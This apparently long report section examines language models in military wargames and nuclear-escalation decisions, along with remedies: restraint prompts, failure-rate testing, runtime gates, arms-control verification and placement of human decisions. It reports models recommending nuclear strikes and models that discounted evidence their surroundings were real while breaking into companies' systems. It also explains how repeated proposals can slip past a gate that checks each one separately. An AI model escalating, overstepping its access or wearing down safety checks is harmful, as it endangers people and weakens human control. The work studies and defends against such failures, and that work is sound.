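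A later experiment, reported in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), offers some support. Nine models played the same round of a game between two fictional countries competing for a resource, choosing a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch. Only the language of the prompt changed, while the history, options and aims stayed the same. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The objective can't explain that difference. Japanese-language writing about nuclear weapons might explain it, but the experiment does not establish the reason.

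Training on strategic writings cannot fully explain escalation either. Large models were presumably trained on much of the same strategic literature, yet the share of nuclear recommendations in the benchmark varied almost threefold between them. Panda and Reddie offer their account only as a plausible one.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that the goal set by the game may be responsible for escalation. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, through a military crisis over a disputed border. The players could make any move instead of choosing from a list.

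In the first set-up, the players chose their own aims and avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons to raise the stakes. The players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In the third set-up, Red received the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms. This set-up was the first to lead to nuclear use.

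This fits several earlier results. GPT-3.5 committed less violence when Rivera and colleagues removed its goals, and GPT-5.2 changed most when Payne's game made restraint incompatible with winning. It also fits Touchent's observation that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models answer when the same decision is a move in an academic game. A model may choose an action in a game that it would not recommend as advice, in which case simulations could overstate the danger of consulting it directly.

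#### Why three set-ups cannot settle it

League and Dawson played each set-up only a few times. Suppose, for illustration, that they played each three times, and that every game had a 30 percent chance of nuclear use whatever Red's objective was. Six peaceful games followed by at least one nuclear game in the last three would still occur about 8 percent of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

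Players in League and Dawson's games, unlike those in Payne's, could also set their own goals and invent their own moves. League and Dawson say they do not know which of these differences mattered. A list of moves that includes many forms of attack might draw a model towards them. When Jensen and colleagues let models in the benchmark reject all the listed options, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to combine options or attach conditions. This is limited evidence that the list distorts some answers but does not create the tendency to escalate.

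The explanations can also be true together. An order to settle a dispute on Red's terms doesn't mention nuclear weapons, and a cautious player might pursue it by negotiating for years. For the order to lead to a nuclear strike, the model has to connect the two, and it may have learned that connection from strategic writing. In the tournament, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply only when it faced a deadline, whereas Claude did so without one.

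#### The proposed experiment

League and Dawson want to take a single scenario and a single version of one model, fixed so that its developer can't update it halfway through. They would vary whether the model sets its own goals or receives one, and whether it picks moves from a list or invents them. That gives four combinations. Existing studies have touched on each of them, but with different models, scenarios and measures:

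| | No goal set by the game | Goal set by the game |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of moves | League and Dawson: no nuclear attacks in two set-ups | League and Dawson: nuclear use in one set-up |
| Moves from a list | Rivera and colleagues: fewer severe actions by GPT-3.5, no clear change in two other models | Payne: 95 percent of games reached the tactical nuclear level |

If nuclear use were common in the right-hand column and rare in the left, the goal would be the main cause. If it were common in the bottom row and rare in the top, the list of moves would be the likely cause. If it were common in all four versions, the cause would probably be the model or something else the versions share, such as the scenario.

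League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. With 100 runs of each combination, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 14 percentage points between any two combinations. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as the one they saw, but it could miss one as small as the framing effects in the benchmark.

Testing a single model could not distinguish Payne's explanation from Panda and Reddie's, because a model's disposition may itself come from the text it was trained on. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different collections of strategic writing, which would cost far more. A result from one model also might not hold for others, so League and Dawson plan to repeat the work on several.

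The experiment would also need more than one kind of goal. "Resolve the dispute on your terms" and "win more territory by turn 15" both make compromise a failure. Two rivals can both achieve an objective such as "keep the border where it is", but nobody yet knows whether models given one like it would still resort to nuclear weapons.

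## Do instructions to show restraint work, and how would anyone know?

An armed force can try the easiest remedy, asking the model for restraint, without waiting for that experiment. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* by rebuilding the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' wargame. A single small model, Mistral-7B, played all eight countries. The researchers regarded it as a hard test because it had little training against harmful answers and they expected it to escalate readily.

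One version of the experiment added a 50-word summary of research on escalation to the model's instructions. Another asked the model to write private thoughts, before acting, on how to balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others. A third asked for private thoughts on de-escalation. A fourth lowered the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Each version ran ten times.

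| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of research added | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Thoughts on balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |
| Original instructions, temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Original instructions, temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |

With the original instructions, each country took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per run, or about six in total over the ten runs. With the de-escalation prompt there were none, and other violence fell by more than 80 percent. The countries still escalated, but more slowly. By the last day the average score was 6.5 with the prompt and 11.1 without it.

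The summary of research had little effect, even though it included a warning that an enemy might misread a military move. Asking the model for thoughts on de-escalation worked better, possibly because the request also indicated what the user wanted. If so, the prompt in effect slightly changed the model's objective.

A language model picks each word from candidates with different probabilities, and a low temperature makes it favour the likeliest more strongly. Suppose a model at temperature 1 would choose a warning 60 percent of the time and a strike 40 percent of the time. At 0.5 it would warn about 69 percent of the time, and near zero it would always warn. If the probabilities were reversed, it would always strike near zero. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers matched on only 43 percent of escalation questions. A low temperature should reduce this kind of disagreement, but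 an officer could easily mistake the consistency for good judgment.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They expect governments to adopt the models anyway, and think that users with no technical training can do a lot to manage the risk. They also note that governments sometimes want to escalate, so a model's advice should fit its user's needs. But they didn't measure whether the countries still achieved their aims. A country that opened peace talks every day while it lost its territory would have scored very well. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 showed restraint in open-ended games and lost every one it played against another model.

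### Restraint when a crisis is already under way

*To Nuke or Not to Nuke* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested similar wording at moments when a model had been about to escalate. The tests used Civilization V, a commercial strategy game in which players run an economy, develop technology, negotiate and fight, and can win without conquering anyone. Nuclear weapons become available late in the game and are one option among dozens. The model sets an authorisation level from 0, which forbids their use, to 100, which allows it whenever the tactical conditions are right. Other software moves the units and fires the weapons.

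From earlier games between models, the researchers took 130 tense moments at which a model had raised this setting by at least 10 points or put it at 80 or more. They returned to the point just before each decision and gave it to 13 models, three times under each of eight prompt conditions. The conditions combined three changes:

- An ethical prompt asked the model to consider the ethical impact of its decisions and described the harm that nuclear weapons do to civilians.
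- A high-stakes prompt told the model that "this is NOT A GAME" and that its actions had real effects.
- A deletion removed the reasons that the previous player had written down for its earlier decisions.

Each change affected less than 1 percent of a very long prompt. On average, the ethical prompt lowered the authorisation by 9.5 points and the deletion lowered it by 7.1. The two together lowered it further. The high-stakes prompt had no clear effect by itself. No change or combination of changes reliably eliminated escalation.

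Models also varied widely around these averages. Gemma-4 and MiniMax-M2.7 responded only to the deletion. Gemini 3.5 Flash lowered its authorisation by 22.5 points under the ethical prompt, but by only 3.1 points when it was also given the high-stakes prompt. An officer who adds "this is real" to make a model more careful might therefore make it less careful.

Even an instruction unrelated to restraint can change how often a model launches a nuclear strike. In one scenario in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and did not need a nuclear strike, but launched one in 40 percent of runs. When it was also ordered to write all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93 percent.

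#### Where the ethical reasoning failed

Most of the models in the Civilization study wrote out their reasoning in full before they acted, so the researchers could look for where ethics dropped out. Ethics usually never came up. Without the ethical prompt, most models used no ethical terms, and even Kimi-K2.6, which wrote the most, used them in only 3.6 percent of cases.

The models often did not reason about ethics when asked to. With the ethical prompt alone, only 28 percent of their written reasoning contained ethical terms. An earlier, general request to consider ethics, which did not mention nuclear weapons, had little effect.

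When ethical reasoning did appear, strategic arguments could outweigh it. Of 880 examples that contained ethical terms, about half also included an appeal to credible deterrence, and 39 percent included a claim that the situation was critical, which was associated with a higher authorisation. Gemma-4 discussed ethics when prompted but escalated much as it had before.

Authorisations varied with how the model interpreted the ethical prompt. In about 14 percent of the examples, the model treated it as an order, and authorisations were about 30 points lower than the other factors would predict. In another 67 percent, the model treated it as something to take into account, and authorisations were about 14 points lower than predicted. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that an instruction acts as a penalty of unknown size.

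#### Inherited reasons

The effect of deleting the earlier reasons matters for any military system that hands decisions from one model to another. The prompt presented those reasons as the model's own, although a different model had often written them. When they were deleted, most models described the situation as a crisis less often and were more likely to discuss ethics when the prompt asked for it. When they were left in, only about 6 percent of the examples mentioned them, so an officer who read the reasoning would seldom have learned that part of the pressure to escalate came from a previous decision.

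A force could pass only facts and decisions to the next model and keep the reasons in a log for human reviewers. The next model might then reverse a sound decision because it didn't have the reasons for it. Chen and colleagues replayed single decisions, so their study can't show how often that would happen.

They caution against using prompts as safeguards when the stakes are high. Their test was harsher than Elbaum and Panter's because every moment came from a game in which a model had escalated. It was also less direct, since a high authorisation doesn't always lead to a launch. Both studies found that a few sentences can lower escalation on average. That helps an officer who can reject a model's advice, but it is much less reassuring when the system itself can act, because one bad decision in a thousand may be enough to start a war.

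### What does a clean test prove?

Elbaum and Panter saw no nuclear actions in ten runs with the de-escalation prompt. If the true chance of a nuclear action in each run is *p*, the chance of seeing none in ten runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 26 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the result is therefore compatible with nuclear action in up to about a quarter of such runs.

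The ten runs also don't provide 80 independent tests, one for each country in each run, because the countries in a run react to one another. The six or so nuclear actions under the original instructions may have come from only a few runs. If two of the ten runs under those instructions had involved nuclear use, ten runs under the new prompt would all avoid it about 11 percent of the time even if changing the prompt had no effect. The fall in the average score is much stronger evidence because it draws on every action the countries took.

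With 95% confidence, *n* runs without an event rule out any event rate above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the middle three rows of this table, and the other rows use the same formula. The last column shows the probability of at least one event in 100 crises if the true rate were at that upper limit.

| Clean runs | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one event in 100 crises |
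|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 29 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1% |

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a force needs about 30,000 runs without an event. If one event occurs, it needs about 47,000 runs in total.

Anyone relying on a failure rate also has to know what it refers to. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which concerns software agents that earn more freedom by performing well, warns that a low failure rate per action doesn't mean a low chance of failure over many actions. An agent that fails in 0.5 percent of actions has a 99.3 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,000. The paper adds that a record built under human review measures how the agent performs under review, while the operator wants to know how the agent will perform without review.

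These calculations assume that the runs are independent and equally likely to fail. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that developers may also adjust a system until it passes the test. And the result covers only conditions like those tested. GPT-5.2's games without deadlines, for example, were a poor guide to its games with them. Running one scenario 30,000 times would reveal little about how the model behaves in any other, and a new version of the model would need a new test.

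Behaviour in exercises may not carry over to real crises either. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises, and that these models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

#### Testing a crisis one step at a time

Nuclear use usually comes at the end of a crisis with several steps, so testers might save effort by checking each step separately. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what such tests can show about an AI agent that must pass a series of milestones to complete a dangerous task. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten of its attempts at each. If any failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show, with 97.5 percent confidence, that its chance of completing the task within 169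 attempts is at most 1 percent. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same results support that limit for only ten attempts.

Escalation is closer to the case in which the agent keeps its progress. A navy that has lost a ship doesn't return to a peacetime footing after one quiet hour. Suppose a crisis has four thresholds, and each decision carries a 5 percent chance of crossing the next one. Over 20 decisions, the chance of crossing all four is about 1 in 10,000 if every peaceful decision resets the crisis, and about 1 in 60 if none does. Real crises probably fall between the two, because apologies and pauses can undo some of the damage. But a test that starts each run from a calm opening could greatly understate the danger.

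Proof can sometimes reduce the amount of testing needed. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), testing alone would take about three billion clean runs to show that a program fails less than once in a billion. If engineers can prove that the program works for all but one in a thousand of its inputs, they only have to test the rest, which would take about three million clean runs. Engineers have little hope of proving such a thing about a large language model's judgment in a crisis, but they may be able to prove it about a short program that checks the model's orders.

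### Limits enforced by separate software

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), a paper on enforcing rules on language models, calls rules written into a prompt "Pretty Please" requests and advises against relying on them when ordinary software could enforce the same rules. *WARBENCH* (2026), which tested models on 136 military scenarios governed by the laws of war, shows why enforcement is needed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 92 percent for compliance. If it had a 92 percent chance of obeying the law in each decision, it would get through ten independent decisions without a violation only 43 percent of the time.

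Engineers have long built separate safeguards for machines whose main controls are too complicated to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a filter between the controller and the machine that monitors the system and intervenes when necessary. One example is the US Air Force system that takes control of an aircraft about to hit the ground. A weapon could have a similar filter between the language model and the trigger.

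Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove what a gate that checks a controller's proposed actions can guarantee. The gate estimates the situation from its sensors, then works out which actions would be safe in every situation the sensors haven't ruled out. It lets a proposed action through if it is one of these. Otherwise the system switches to a fallback, which for a weapon might be to hold fire.

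The chance that the system ever breaks its limits is then no more than

**Γ + ε + η**

where Γ (the Greek letter gamma) is the chance that the true situation is ever one that the gate has wrongly ruled out, ε (epsilon) is the total chance of an error when it works out the safe actions, and η (eta) is the chance that the design was wrong, for instance because the fallback wasn't safe after all. A gate that uses a fixed calculation, with no element of chance, can bring ε down to zero.

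No term in the sum depends on the controller, so, unlike a prompt, the gate can guarantee that the bound would still hold if a force replaced its language model in the middle of a mission, even with one that an enemy had sabotaged. But this is true only if the controller has no other route to the weapon and cannot cause the gate to make an exception. The bound would fail if the gate skipped its checks whenever the model reported high confidence, or if an officer copied the model's rejected order into another system.

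Wan and colleagues also show a weakness in a common design, in which a gate tests each proposal separately. A language model can easily propose something else after a refusal. If the gate wrongly approves 5 percent of unsafe proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 40 percent with ten unsafe proposals and 92 percent with 50. Repeated attempts are enough for this to happen, even if no one intends harm. A gate that works out all the permitted actions beforehand avoids the problem.

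#### Why the proof depends on sensing

If the calculation is fixed and the design is sound, nearly all the remaining risk is in Γ. The gate can enforce a limit only if it can determine whether the limit applies.

Suppose a drone may attack ordinary military radars but not radars in a nuclear early-warning network. Let *a* be the chance that the gate allows an attack on an early-warning radar, and *b* the chance that it blocks an attack on an ordinary one. Let *d* measure how well the sensors can distinguish the two, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Wan and colleagues prove that *a* + *b* + *d* must be at least 1.

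If the two kinds of radar look identical, *d* is 0, and a gate that allows 95 percent of attacks on ordinary radars must allow at least 95 percent of attacks on early-warning radars. If *d* is 0.5, the gate must still allow at least 45 percent. Better software can't lower these minimums, because the drone doesn't have the information to tell the radars apart more reliably. Planners can keep the drone away from places where early-warning radars might be, or forbid attacks on all radars. Either choice gives up some targets that the force may want to hit.

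Rules also have to be in a form that software can check. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a filter can enforce only limits it can evaluate, and that the filter doesn't establish whether its picture of the situation is correct. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) uses "certified" only for guarantees that rest on fixed definitions or stated assumptions.

*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives sample rules for a military checkpoint. One forbids pursuit beyond the perimeter without authorisation, which a gate can check against a map. Another forbids lethal force unless sensor evidence confirms hostile intent, which is harder to check because sensors can record a car's speed but not why the driver is hurrying. Someone has to decide what counts as confirmation, and the gate will enforce that decision exactly, even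 if it is a bad one.

| Limit | What the gate has to know | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No shots across a border | Where the weapon and target are | An enemy sends false navigation signals |
| No more than 40 shots without approval | How many shots the whole force has fired | Units lose contact and each keeps its own count |
| No attacks on early-warning radars | What each radar is for | The intelligence is out of date |
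| No force without hostile intent | What the other side means to do | No sensor measures it |

Adding a second safeguard helps less if both depend on the same information. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a filter using the same corrupted camera feed or map as the planning system can fail along with it. If two safeguards each fail 1 percent of the time, both will fail together once in 10,000 times if the failures are independent, but as often as once in 100 if they have the same cause. *R-BED* therefore advises against assuming independence without evidence. A ship's gate should have its own sensors where possible, though an enemy who is jamming one set will probably try to jam the other.

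Delay also weakens filters. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, stresses that a filter needs current information and must act while correction is still possible. A filter can stop a shot before launch, but it can't recall a shell if the target turns out to be an airliner.

Like any constraint, a gate prevents only the acts its designers listed. Its main value for controlling escalation is a firm limit on the worst things a machine can do by itself.

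### Could rivals check each other's limits?

A government that trusts the controls on its own military AI still has to worry about the enemy's controls. If two navies both limit their fire, each has less reason to shoot first, but only if each believes the other's limit is real.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), researchers at an American national laboratory, compare verifying an AI model's restraint with nuclear inspections in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz write that nobody has a comparable way to verify that an advanced AI model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Examining a model's internal workings doesn't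 yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

A gate should be easier to verify than a model because it can be a short program with a definite rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips with a secure processor that could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used, without revealing everything else about it. States might use such chips to show one another that their drones require a human in the loop. If rivals didn't trust a common design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed.

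The paper calls the military use of this idea "quite speculative". A chip that only reports what a drone is doing gives no protection once the drone's owner stops the reports. A chip that enforces the rule would offer stronger assurance, but in a war the owner might replace it with an unrestricted one. Inspectors would have to confirm that replacing the chip was difficult, but without learning too much about the drone. Governments may also want to hide the limits from a rival that could exploit them.

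Cheating is harder to catch when it involves only a few devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors could examine one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a state had tampered with 1,000 of them, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. If it had tampered with ten, the chance would be about 1 percent. Ten altered drones would be enough to start a firefight, whereas a secret project to train a powerful model might need thousands of chips.

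Most work on verifying AI agreements concerns the development of powerful models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, examines how the United States and China could check each other's compliance when either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Fujimoto and Benz suggest studying whether limits on computing power would reduce the risks of military AI. Such limits might restrain large planning systems, but the boats in the strait could run their dangerous rules on ordinary computers.

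The record of earlier treaties is mixed too. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have never used their right to demand a "challenge" inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, and states have violated it. Fujimoto and Benz think military AI will probably be even harder to verify than biological research, because software is intangible, changes quickly and often has civilian uses. They acknowledge the objection that openness can expose weaknesses to an enemy, but they still favour arms control, arguing that each state has an interest in its adversaries keeping humans in charge of their weapons.

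For now, rivals can verify where machines are more easily than how they will behave. Two navies could agree to keep their unmanned boats 20 kilometres apart, and each could check the other's compliance by radar without either having to reveal its software. An inspector might take weeks to discover a changed firing rule, but radar would show at once that a boat had come too close, and a person might still have time to ask why it was there.

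## Where should human decisions be placed?

An officer who sees on radar that an unmanned boat has come too close may not have the authority to respond. In an invented example, a government sends three warships to patrol off a disputed coast that its neighbour holds. The ships carry six surveillance drones, four strike drones, and interceptors that can shoot down incoming missiles. Each ship has a captain, and a commodore commands the group. A fleet commander ashore, the defence minister and the head of government are above the commodore. The government has to decide which of these people must approve which actions, and what the machines should do if nobody answers a request for approval.

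### Seven control points

A control point is a stage where a system must wait for a person's decision or where a person can stop it. The earliest comes when ministers set the objective. They need to know what they want from the patrol, what they would rather give up than fight over, and how the neighbour is likely to react. Careful ministers can avoid setting an objective that can be met only by force. For example, a drone ordered to watch the strait until Friday can turn back, but it may not be able to if its orders are to clear the strait by Friday.

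Ministers and commanders lose some of this control if a language model turns the objective into tasks. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that agents built on language models create their own sub-goals and reorder them as the situation changes. In one of her examples, a commander tells an agent to maintain air superiority over a sector. The agent divides this into surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions. When a new radar track appears, it changes the priorities without waiting for a person to decide.

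Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), thinks a later approval can't fix this, because the person approving relies on the agent's interpretation of the battle. She concludes that armed forces can't justify using such agents to combine sensor data or manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future. Separate software could still enforce fixed limits on an agent, such as a ban on firing across a border, but it wouldn't show the commander whether the agent had mistaken a patrol for an attack.

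The fleet commander then approves the mission. To do this, the commander must know the whole plan and what other forces are doing nearby, since a routine drone flight can look like preparation for an invasion if an air exercise begins the same morning. Mission approval is the best place to catch inadvertent escalation that builds up over many acts, such as a series of strikes that each carry a small risk of hitting an early-warning radar.

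A captain usually decides whether to activate a system, and needs to know what is in the area now and how the system will behave there. Boulanin and colleagues set the standard at "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects where it will operate. The activation decision can prevent accidents like those involving Patriot batteries in 2003, whose settings suited a different threat. If the weapon has no data link, activation is the last decision a human makes.

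Requiring approval for each engagement means that a person decides whether the weapon fires. That person, perhaps a lieutenant, needs to know what the target is and whether it is doing anything hostile, preferably from evidence other than the system's own classification. A refusal can prevent an accidental strike or stop a series of automated responses between the two sides. Boulanin and colleagues warn that if the person approves engagements without examining them, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon.

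The people who know most about the political consequences of an attack are usually far senior to those who know most about the target. A careful lieutenant may recognise a patrol boat without knowing that its government agreed to talks an hour ago. A senior person should therefore decide on some acts even when the target is clearly lawful, including the first shot, the first flight over the neighbour's territory and the first use of a new kind of weapon. Under such a rule, the planners in Bosnia would have had to seek approval before using Tomahawks. Whoever approves crossing one of these thresholds needs to know how the other side is likely to see it and how negotiations stand. Requiring approval can prevent inadvertent escalation, but only at thresholds listed in advance.

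Authority should also expire unless someone renews it. Suppose that every hour of a crisis brings a 2 percent chance of an event, such as a cease-fire offer, that ought to cancel a permission to strike. The chance of at least one such event is about 38 percent over 24 hours and 8 percent over four. A four-hour limit makes someone ask what has changed, which can prevent a strike that no longer makes sense. But renewing a permission six times a day can become a habit, done without checking.

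Expiry also works better than a veto when communications are bad. An enemy who blocks messages can stop a veto from reaching the weapon, but can only prevent the renewal of an expiring permission, because the permission runs out on the weapon's own clock.

Of all the decisions about a system, stopping it should require the least knowledge and the lowest rank. A watch officer who sees two groups of drones reacting to each other faster and faster can call one group off without knowing what started the exchange. That can end the exchange before it grows, and if the officer was wrong, the commodore can send the drones back. But a stop order can't mean the same thing for every system. A strike drone can hold its fire, but switching off interceptors during a missile attack could lead to the loss of a ship and start a war.

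### Controls on the weapon, its surroundings and its users

People can also control a weapon through conditions they set beforehand. Boulanin and colleagues' 2020 study, which the Stockholm-based institute SIPRI carried out with the International Committee of the Red Cross, sorts controls into three types:

- Limits on the weapon cover matters such as its targets and operating time.
- Controls on the environment keep people and objects away from the weapon, for example through warnings, barriers or exclusion zones.
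- Controls on the interaction between person and machine cover what users can see, when they can intervene and how well they are trained.

Boulanin and colleagues expect most uses to need all three types of control, with one making up for weaknesses in another. Interceptors act too fast for close supervision, so their users rely more on restricting target types and operating in an empty stretch of sea. A drone that searches crowded water for hours needs much closer supervision. The researchers also insist that decisions made during design or planning can't replace control at the time of use.

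Some measures meant to keep weapons lawful, ethically acceptable and effective could cause escalation off a disputed coast. An exclusion zone keeps fishing boats away from the interceptors, but declaring one also means telling the neighbour to stay out of water it considers its own. Whoever approves the crossing of thresholds should therefore decide whether to declare the zone, even though its purpose is to protect civilians.

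Supervision also takes people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

**people = vehicles + payloads + 1**

The extra person is a safety officer. If each of the group's ten drones carries one payload, either a camera or a weapon, flying them all takes 21 people. With nine people, the group could fly four. If a commodore flies all ten with nine people, the plan may still include every control point, but the operators won't have enough attention to use them.

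### Matching control to the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single level of control suits every weapon. They criticise the Dutch government's view that human control at the planning stage is enough, because a loitering weapon may search for hours while the situation changes. But a ban on all autonomy would also forbid missile defences that few people object to.

One proposal uses "bridge rules" to link a weapon's use to the human control it requires. The "if" part of each rule describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part sets one of five levels of control.

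| Level | What the person does | When the proposal allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that a program suggests | By default |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that a program has selected | If states agree, for example for targets people chose during planning |
| 4 | Can veto an attack that a program starts | If states agree, and only for defence against objects such as missiles |
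| 5 | Plays no further part after activation | Not allowed, unless the area and time are so tightly limited that the choice of target is really a person's |

Every weapon would need level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed on an exception. The ability to loiter, learn or operate in a swarm makes a weapon harder to predict, so it would count in favour of stricter control. At every level, a person would have to be able to stop a malfunction, answer for the result and make the moral decision to use force.

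Armed forces sometimes tighten human control over targeting themselves. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could only search for its own targets inside an area a person had marked. It didn't meet the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force ordered a modification that lets a person pick the target with a laser.

In the naval group, the interceptors could operate at level 4 if other states agreed, and the strike drones would need level 1 or 2. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect their rules to reduce the danger of runaway exchanges between weapons, because most attacks would have to wait for a person. They acknowledge that some defensive weapons would be an exception, which is a serious gap because automated defences on both sides can also trigger each other. In the strait, each boat's designers probably thought they were programming it to defend itself.

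The levels also leave out two things that matter for escalation. They apply only to the use of weapons, so they don't cover the surveillance drones, even though flying one over the coast could cause a crisis. They also specify what a person must do but not who that person must be, so a lieutenant who personally selects a target on the neighbour's mainland satisfies the strictest level.

### What is each decision for?

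Policies usually call for human involvement without explaining what it is supposed to achieve. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" can take many forms, and that policymakers need to distinguish these forms before they can write effective rules. According to a summary by PRIO (2025), she wants policies to state why people should be involved, what kind of involvement is needed and exactly what the policy governs.

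Suppose the navy requires a captain's signature before a strike drone attacks. If the signature is meant to prevent mistakes, the captain needs the drone's video and practice in recognising ships. If it is meant to establish responsibility, the captain needs enough information, and enough freedom to refuse, to be fairly blamed for the result. Neither arrangement does much to prevent escalation, which the fleet commander may be able to judge better than the captain.

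Stating the purpose of a signature also makes it possible to check whether it works. A captain who approves 100 accurate strikes has done well at preventing mistakes, but may have helped to widen the war. But separate purposes can lead to separate signatures, and each one takes time. The navy would have to decide which signatures one person can handle.

### Designing and testing a control point

Once the navy knows what a human decision is for, it must choose when people should make it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prior control from real-time control. Under prior control, people decide before a problem arises, so they have time to think but must guess at the circumstances. Under real-time control, they can know the circumstances but may not have time to think. The paper recommends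 making as many decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late changes.

It can be hard to tell whether people made a decision in advance. Van Diggelen and colleagues think a guided torpedo only carries out the decision people made when they launched it. They are less sure about an unmanned vessel programmed to attack any contact it classifies as a threat, because the vessel may have some freedom in interpreting the order.

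Their method starts with scenarios, including some in which things go wrong. Soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians look for the moments when values conflict, such as a choice between privacy and safety. Designers then divide the work between people and machines using "team design patterns". For a surveillance drone that may come across civilians, there are several options:

- Before the flight, a person forbids the drone to fly low over civilians.
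- A person watches the flight and takes over if civilians appear.
- The drone recognises that civilians are present and asks a person what to do.

The same patterns could help control escalation. For instance, the drone could ask for a decision when it approaches the neighbour's coast. That pattern works only if the drone can notice the problem. It can use a map to tell when it is near the coast, but it has no way to tell that the neighbour's government has become more nervous since yesterday.

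The researchers propose testing a design by whether people feel in control, whether they have the skill, time and awareness to decide well, and whether they later consider the team's decisions ethically appropriate. In an early trial, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion, working with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. Some said human control mattered but they didn't want to approve large numbers of robot actions. The soldiers also felt less in control when they couldn't tell what an out-of-sight robot was doing. The researchers added requirements to limit communication and to help soldiers track the robots' location and activities.

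A trial with eight people can reveal faults in a design, but it can't show that the design is safe. Feeling in control is also weak evidence about escalation, because an officer can feel in control of an act that the other side misreads. The navy could test for such misreadings by having one team of officers run a simulated patrol while another team plays the neighbour. Afterwards, it could compare what the first team meant to signal with what the second team thought was happening.

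### When the link fails

A default action is what a system does when it needs a human decision and receives none. Bad weather, a broken antenna or enemy jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. Armed forces want autonomy partly for this reason. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), autonomous weapons could allow operations where communications are poor or blocked. But Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the Pentagon's own directive lists degraded communications as a possible cause of failure in such weapons.

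Holding fire is the obvious default for a strike drone, because it ends the drone's part in any exchange. Designers still have to decide where the drone should go, since one that circles until it runs out of fuel might crash on the neighbour's territory. Holding fire is much more dangerous for interceptors, because an attack they don't stop could sink a ship, and a government that has just lost a ship and its crew will find it hard to show restraint.

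Withdrawing takes a drone out of danger and may show that the group doesn't want a fight. But it also gives up the area, so the neighbour may learn that it can take water by jamming drones. The drone needs reliable navigation to get home, and an enemy jamming its link may also be interfering with its navigation, which could send it across the border it was trying to avoid. Boulanin and colleagues mention self-destruction as another fail-safe, but the neighbour could mistake an explosion near its coast for an attack.

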